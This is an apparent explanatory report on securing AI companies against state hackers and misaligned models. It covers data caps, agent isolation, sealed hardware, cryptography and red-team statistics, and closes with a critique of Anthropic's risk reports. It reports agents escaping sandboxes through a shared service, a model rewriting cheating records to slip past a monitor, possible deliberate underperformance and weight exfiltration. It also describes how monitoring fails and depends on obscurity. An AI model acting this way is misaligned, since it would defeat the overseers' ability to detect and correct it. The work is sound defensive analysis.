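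Compression can help the defender too. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, found that shortening a model's answers and then compressing them reduced them to about 3 percent of their original size. At that rate, the 1-gigabyte cap would serve about 1.1 million users. But users would get shortened answers, and a computer outside the capped system would need a language model to decode them.

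When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data and systems that can block suspicious traffic. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says its security controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers.

*SC 7.10* goes further by calling for hardware to enforce the cap, so that the cap holds even if nobody detects the attempt. It is part of SL5, a proposed security standard for AI companies facing the most capable states. According to the standard, the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

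A cap gives little protection to small secrets. A company can also check its model's answers for hidden data, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes this as a detection method that is not sufficient on its own. In tests reported in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or piece of a word) went unnoticed for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take fewer than 9,000. It is better to keep the key where the model cannot read it.

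### Isolation between agents

OpenAI's agents that left messages showed that isolation has to cover shared services as well as machines. A company can run each agent on its own virtual machine, give it a private copy of any service it can write to, and erase that copy when the task ends. Each agent is as capable as before, but it cannot build on what the others have found. Isolation also helps against a state actor that has hijacked one agent and hopes to spread to the rest.

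Completely separating agents wastes computing power and prevents them from cooperating on honest work. Gekker and colleagues suggest developing systems that let agents share resources while strictly limiting how much information passes between them.

It is hard to say how low the limit should be. Rinberg and colleagues let a small model, Claude Haiku, ask the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, so only ten bits of information passed between them. On the easier tests, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had failed but a larger model had solved. But it did nearly as well on most of these tests when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from thinking for longer. A tight limit would probably stop agents from sharing a long program, but it might not stop them from sharing a useful hint.

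### Hardware-protected computation

A company can encrypt a model's weights in storage and while they travel between machines, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. *Confidential computing* protects the decrypted weights by running the model in a sealed area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. Before releasing the key to the weights, the company's key server checks a signed statement from the chip that identifies the code running in that area. If the code has changed, the server does not release the key.

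Neither an intruder who controls the rest of the machine nor an agent can then simply copy the weights. But the model inside the seal can still write a harmful program or give a dishonest answer.

Gekker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a sustained attack by a leading state. Even the most advanced depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. They propose a *secure weight module*, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, run the model and accept only a few commands. They expect building it to take several years and suggest keeping the performance loss below 10 percent. A company that lost the full 10 percent would need about 11 percent more hardware for the same work. The device would not stop a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers.

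Sealed hardware can also hinder the company's own security staff, who would have to investigate an incident without seeing inside the sealed area. Gekker and colleagues list this as one of the unsolved problems that discourage companies from using sealed hardware.

### Formal verification

Testing checks a program on some of the inputs it might receive. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that the program meets its specification on all of them. The specification might state that no agent can send more than 1 gigabyte a day to the internet. If a proof covers the code that enforces this limit, an agent could make another million attempts without finding an input that the code mishandles.

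Gekker and colleagues suggest proving that upload limits and boundaries between agents hold and that activity logs are complete. Such proofs used to take so much expert labor that few companies attempted them, but AI models that write code may greatly reduce that labor. The company does not have to trust the model that writes a proof, because a separate program can check the proof. But a person still has to read the specification, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would not protect the company.

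A proof applies only to what the specification describes. If OpenAI had correctly proved that its agents could reach nothing except the package service, the agents would still have escaped, because the flaws were in that service. No one can write a precise specification for "this change is harmless", so verification suits data caps and access rules much better than it suits code review. Within those limits, verification works against both state actors and models.

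### When the assumption behind a barrier weakens

Several of these barriers rely on encryption, which is secure only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. For the public-key methods that computers use to agree on keys and sign software, nobody has proved that the problems are that hard. Cryptographers trust these methods because many people have tried and failed to find a fast solution to the problems.

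In November 2026, AI weakened the evidence for one of these assumptions. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical attack on *lattice cryptography*. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case with hundreds of dimensions. Certain problems about such grids seem to be hard even for a future quantum computer, so NIST based two of its new standards on them. One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and the other, ML-DSA, produces digital signatures. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency, and the new attack exploits that structure.

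The attack does not break either standard. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage only when the lattice's degree, a measure of its size, becomes extremely large. The standards keep the degree small. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards with this attack. Older attacks need much less work and are still far from practical.

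CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve soon, and does not know whether improvements will threaten the standards. However, Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other results strengthened the case for those lattices.

HAWK, a newer signature scheme also designed to withstand quantum computers, had done worse in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened it. The attack affected no production systems, but a company relying on HAWK alone would have had to replace it.

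On December 3, NIST (2026) said it was still confident in its standards and urged organizations that still use older methods to move to them faster. It also called for a fresh look at earlier projections, given how quickly AI is improving as a tool for analysis. Ryan's advice two days earlier to "do nothing" was for organizations that already use the lattice standards. He thought they were more likely to lose secrets by replacing keys in a hurry and making a mistake.

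The older methods may have a more urgent problem. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had told the US government about recent discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. Officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and it was unclear whether they were referring to Anthropic's lattice results. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the agencies' advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family of methods, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. The NSA's guidance does not say that anyone has broken them.

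Waiting is especially risky against a state actor. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and a company that changes its encryption later cannot protect data they have already recorded. Encryption matters less against a misaligned model inside the company, which usually receives the data already decrypted so that it can do its work.

CIRG recommends combining two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had a 5 percent chance of failing over ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in that time would be 0.25 percent. CIRG also recommends building systems that let a company quickly replace a failed scheme. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes this as the ability to change algorithms while preserving security and continuing to operate.

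The same precautions make sense for other barriers. For each barrier on its list, a company should write down the assumption that barrier depends on, who would notice if the assumption failed, and what would replace the barrier.

### Make failed attempts end access

An attacker who can test a barrier forever may eventually find a flaw in it. Under the capture formula, the attacker's chance of success depends on how often a failed attempt ends the campaign, so the company needs a fast way to withdraw access.

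Some digital passes work without contacting a central server, which makes them quick to check but difficult to cancel. If such a pass lasts two hours and staff catch the agent after ten minutes, the agent could keep its access for another 110 minutes. A system that checks each request with a central server can cut the agent off within seconds, but every request takes longer. Gekker and colleagues think this delay may be acceptable for agents, because their tasks take much longer than the split-second exchanges between ordinary programs.

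The company also has to decide what counts as an attempt. If every refusal ended access, and the company's permission system had the 21 percent error rate of Noyan's, a company whose agents did 2,000 tasks a day might wrongly interrupt 420 of them. It would be better to let an agent ask for more access and cut it off only when it tries to get around a refusal, for example by using another account's password.

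Pausing the agent is usually better than deleting it, because staff can examine what it was doing and, if the alarm was false, let it continue with only a delay. Staff must also revoke any credentials the agent could have shared and disable every account a state actor may hold.

Someone must have the authority to do all this without calling a meeting. Binance lost time during the theft because it was still working out how to revoke access, so a company should practice revoking access before it needs to.

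### Limit damage and keep the means of recovery

Some attacks will succeed anyway, so the company needs to know what happened and be able to undo it. The surrounding systems, rather than the agent, should record each file the agent opens and each message it sends, and store these records on a separate machine. The agent's account should not have permission to change or delete them.

Logs that nobody can alter help against a state actor as well as a model, but they may still contain false statements. If an agent writes that a customer approved a payment, the log is evidence only that the agent wrote it. The company needs a separate record of the approval from the customer's side.

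Backups need the same separation, and they must go back to before the intrusion. Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks for at least five years, so a company that kept only 30 days of backups would have restored the intruder's changes along with its own data. Rebuilding machines from trusted original software is safer, though slower. Reverting a misaligned model to an earlier version has a similar weakness, because that version may have the same fault.

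Gekker and colleagues suggest using recovery to speed up ordinary work too. An agent could make a change while it waits for approval, and the system would undo it if the reviewer refused. This suits edits to a draft program, but not emails or payments, which nobody can reliably take back.

A company can't get stolen weights back, but it can prepare to recognize them. Brown and colleagues tested hidden marks in the weights that identify a model's owner, and found them cheap and reasonably hard to remove. A mark could help investigators prove a theft, but not if a state runs the stolen model in secret, where no outsider can examine it.

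### What the replacements cost in useful work

| Measure | Against a state actor inside the network | Against a misaligned model | Main cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task credentials that expire | Limit what a hijacked agent can reach | Limit what the model can reach | Tasks stop when a permission is missing |
| Outbound data cap | Protects large files, unless a person carries them out | Protects large files | Less output for customers; slow transfers |
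| Isolation between agents | Slows the spread from one agent to others | Stops copies from sharing what they learn | Duplicated computing; less cooperation |
| Confidential computing | Helps, but may fail against a leading state | Protects the weights, not what the model does | Harder monitoring and repair |
| Formal verification | Works for whatever the specification covers | Same | Time to write specifications and renew proofs |
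| Newer encryption | Protects data that the actor records | Little help if the model sees decrypted data | Upgrades; some loss of efficiency |
| Fast revocation | Works if it reaches every foothold | Works if it reaches every copy | Interrupted honest tasks |
| Protected logs and backups | Help with investigation and repair | Same | Storage, and staff time to read the logs |

The proposed SL5 standard shows how heavy the burden on a company can get. *Threat model*, one part of the standard, counts misaligned models as a distinct insider threat, so the standard's restrictions apply to them as well as to foreign states. *Security architecture*, another part, would keep each set of protected weights in one building and allow only tested and signed code to run there. Any transfer above the data cap would have to travel on encrypted disks. *Security architecture* acknowledges that this has serious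 implications for companies that train one model across several sites. The company would also have to guard the disks separately, because they are a route around the cap.

Others object to restrictions that stop useful work altogether. Gekker and colleagues write that companies will use agents extensively whatever the security team prefers, so controls must make that possible. Rescorla considers AI far too powerful to abandon. Shlegeris's doubts about confining agents to a few approved tools support the same objection. None of them measured how much work a given restriction would prevent.

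These objections are strongest against applying the strictest controls everywhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that full isolation and signed code slow an agent's work by 30 percent, and that 5 percent of a company's agents handle weights. Applying these controls to every agent would reduce the agents' total output by 30 percent, while applying them only to those that handle weights would reduce it by 1.5 percent. SL5 similarly lets AI models run research experiments outside the buildings' most protected systems. A company that applied the controls to only 5 percent of its agents would have to ensure that the rest had no route to the weights, including through the agents that handle them.

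## Testing the new defenses and stating what they show

A company that has replaced its weak defenses still has to find out whether the new ones work. An ordinary penetration test, in which hired testers spend two weeks trying to break in from the internet, would mostly check the firewall. Among the priorities that participants scored for Gekker and colleagues, standards for *red-teaming* (test attacks) matched to a particular adversary ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and threat modeling of AI systems that attack their own hosts ranked fifth.

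### Give the test attacker what the real one would have

To imitate a misaligned agent, the test attacker needs the same login, tools, documents and time as the agent. The agent's own model, instructed to attack, is the obvious choice, but it might do badly on purpose, so people or a different model should attack as well. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on whether Claude Mythos Preview might cause serious harm by acting on its own, shows how hard it is to exclude this. Anthropic tested how well the model could carry out a secret second task, then repeated the test with a version trained to refuse less. That version did no better, but Anthropic still could not rule out deliberate underperformance.

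Few companies can spend $10 million on a test, which is the budget RAND assigns to a standard state operation. They can instead give testers what that money would buy, such as an employee's login, the source code and control of one machine, so that the test starts after the break-in. The staff who answer alarms should not know the date, because the test also measures their response. Several of the 2026 incidents began as tests, so someone should also check that the test attacker cannot reach real systems.

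The test should cover every step from the attack to the response. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag suspicious activity, a second stage filters the flags, and researchers read what remains. Anthropic put five records from a red-teaming exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four to the researchers. With only five records, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from 28 to 99.5 percent. The monitors also flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted many computing jobs, but the second stage forwarded neither.

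Some activity may never reach the monitors. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later Anthropic report, describes agents that ran outside monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. One deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out only because the jobs were missing. If a monitor catches 90 percent of the attacks it reads but reads only 60 percent of the activity, the company should count on catching 54 percent of all attacks.

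### Report success against the number of tries

A single pass-or-fail result doesn't show how a defense performs against someone who keeps trying. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite records of cheating to make a training monitor less likely to detect the cheating. After one rewrite, the monitor still rated every case as severe, so a company that stopped testing there would have recorded a pass. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and feedback from the monitor, about 40 percent of the cases fell below that rating.

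Anthropic considers the 50-attempt version unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor. That judgment is reasonable for a model that becomes misaligned by accident, but less so for a state actor that has stolen a copy of the monitor and can practice on it.

An average over many kinds of attack can be just as misleading. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. An early version of one monitor largely withstood five of ten moderately difficult strategies, and a later version scored 7.5 out of ten. But both versions caught almost none of the attacks that used the most effective strategy. A persistent attacker who finds that strategy will keep using it, so the company should report the worst result alongside the average.

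### What a clean record proves

Suppose the test attacker fails every time. The chance of this in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is again the chance that one try succeeds. The largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence makes this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table shows what the attacker could still achieve in 1,000 real tries if p were the highest value consistent with the test results.

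| Clean tries in the test | p could still be | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 real tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

After 300 tries without a breach, the company still cannot rule out a 1 percent chance of a breach on each try, which would make a breach nearly certain over 1,000 tries. To promise at most a 1 percent chance of a breach over 1,000 tries, it would need 300,000 tries without one.

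Even this assumes that the test tries resemble the real ones. Running one idea 300 times with small changes is closer to one try than to 300. If the company installs a new model or changes the defense, it has to start counting again. One successful attack in 300 tries raises the upper limit on p from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. If the company then fixes the flaw, it cannot drop that success and keep the 299 failures, because those failures tested the system before the fix.

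Few companies could stage 300,000 attacks on a defense that involves human reviewers, but a company can learn more from a small test by recording what happened after each failure. Suppose all 300 tries failed and staff shut the attacker out after half of them. If p is at its limit of 1 percent, the capture formula gives a campaign about a 2 percent chance of success. The 300 tries are therefore quite good evidence that a system is secure if it ends access after failures, but nearly worthless if it lets the attacker carry on.

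### Write down the claim

"Our systems are secure against rogue AI" is too vague to test. A sound claim names the adversary, its access, the number of tries, the assumptions and what would refute it. Suppose a company has tested its outbound data cap with 30,000 clean tries. It might claim that an attacker has at most a 10 percent chance of sending out more than 1 gigabyte in a day, on these terms:

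| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Adversary | A hostile version of the company's coding model, with 100 copies that can exchange messages |
| Access | An engineer's login and the cap's design, but no permission to change the cap |
| Number of tries | 1,000 in total, counting all copies together |
| Assumptions | All outgoing traffic passes through the cap, and nobody carries out a disk |
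| What would refute it | A second route out, or more real transfers above the limit than the claim allows |

Someone who doubts the claim can now say which part is wrong. An engineer might know of a backup line that bypasses the cap, or a manager might point out that the company now runs 10,000 copies.

### A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April report contains most of these parts. The adversary is a model that is used heavily inside a powerful organization and might tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes later catastrophe more likely. The report covers harm that the model intends or causes as a side effect of misaligned behavior, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview has the opportunity to take most of the actions in question, so limited permissions alone cannot rule them out.

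The report follows six pathways to harm. For each one, Anthropic asks whether the model would try and whether it would succeed, and rates every mitigating factor as weak or moderate. It rates none as strong. One factor that recurs throughout is that the model probably has no inclination to try. A defender who assumes a hostile model has to cross that factor out, which leaves the following:

| Pathway | What remains if the model does try |
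|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, on a wide scale | Human checking of its work (moderate); monitoring and training pressure to perform well (both weak) |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Monitoring (moderate); human checking (weak) |
| Planting flaws in code for later models to use | Monitoring and other security (both moderate) |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Data review and future safeguards (both weak) |
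| Copying model weights out and running independently | Limited harm if it succeeds (moderate); monitoring and weight security (both weak) |
| Running unmonitored copies inside the company | Monitoring and checks on computing use (both weak) |

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low, though higher than for earlier models. The table is consistent with this conclusion, because Anthropic had evidence that the model lacked hostile goals. But the conclusion should not reassure someone whose threat model assumes hostile goals.

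The number of tries matters here too. In tests where a model had to complete a secret second task unnoticed, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 percent of runs with long written reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic calls this low in absolute terms. But over 100 independent tries with no consequence for failure, the chance of at least one success would be 98 percent, so the low rate limits the risk only if someone acts on the early failures.

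Anthropic expects more than one chance to catch an attack, because it thinks a model that attacked once would probably attack again. It calculates that a model trying to attack exactly once would fail about 63 percent of the time, even if it chose the best possible rate of attack. That figure includes the 37 percent of cases in which the model never attacks. When the model does attack, it does so exactly once 58 percent of the time, so the calculation does not support Anthropic's expectation for a model that careful. Anthropic has better evidence from tests in which Mythos Preview was poor at acting at a chosen low rate.

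Anthropic knows of weaknesses in its monitoring but thinks the model is unlikely to exploit them because the model does not know about them. It admits that these safeguards "rely to a significant extent on security by obscurity". Under the classification used earlier, that part of the protection is concealment, and it would weaken if details of the monitoring reached the model's training data.

Anthropic also gives less weight than before to its experience with earlier models. That experience suggests that its way of building models probably does not tend to produce consistent hostile goals, because earlier models were too poor at keeping secrets to hide such a goal through heavy use, and nobody saw signs of one. But the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases, and a more capable model might hide what its predecessors could not. Giving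 past experience less weight is sensible for the same reason that a company should restart its count of clean tries after changing models.

The report is weakest in explaining what would refute it. Anthropic says that many findings could make key parts of the assessment inapplicable to a later model, but the section on this subject lists none. By August, Anthropic had raised its risk estimate from very low to low because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still held that its formal arguments probably supported "very low". If evidence can change the conclusion without changing those arguments, readers cannot easily tell what would overturn them.

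The August report added two pathways, covering harm to other AI developers and to government decisions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that addressing a list of known dangers gives little assurance about unexpected ones, unless the defenders designed their safeguards without that list in mind. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misconduct, since a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing and nobody noticed until a later review. In its April report, Anthropic claims more narrowly that its pathways, and others with similar causes and remedies, cover the vast majority of the risk. That is easier to defend, but it still depends on new dangers resembling the old ones.

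### RAND's five security levels

The RAND study that defined the five levels of attacker also defined five security levels for protecting model weights. The security levels rank a company's defenses by which attackers they would probably stop, so buying more products does not by itself raise the company's level.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 |
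| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

A security level defines the adversary and its budget, but a company making a claim still has to state its assumptions and how many tries the adversary gets. The scale is also about theft of the weights. A model can ruin a safety experiment without stealing them, so a high level alone does not show that the company could stop this sabotage.

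A misaligned model may combine an employee's access with the hacking skill of a much better funded attacker, so it does not fit neatly at SL3 with human insiders. RAND judged that robust protection against the most capable states was not yet possible and would need help from the national security community.

### Which attackers company frameworks leave out

AI companies publish frameworks that describe how they manage severe risks. A reader should check which attackers each framework excludes before relying on it.

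Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, counts models as insiders. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and search them for concerning behavior by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The policy mentions SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For the most capable models, those recommendations extend to restricting malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive.

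Anthropic claims narrower protection for its weights. In April it claimed to protect them against most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It excluded state attackers with capabilities such as the ability to chain previously unknown flaws, and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The August report kept both exclusions, according to ai.rud.is, and stated that no leading AI developer could yet stop such attackers.

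Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in May 2025. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, and that outsiders seeking dangerous help were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal the model. It also said that the danger from AI systems doing research was mostly that they could sabotage the work from within, which does not require stealing weights.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also treated misaligned models separately from the theft of weights. Google DeepMind tied its security recommendations to RAND's levels. Both companies may have changed their frameworks since.

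This separation can leave a gap when the model itself steals the weights. A model that works on systems that process the weights has the access of a sophisticated insider, which Anthropic's claim about weight security does not cover. In the April report, Anthropic considers a model that copies out its own weights, but rates weight security as only a weak mitigating factor in that case.
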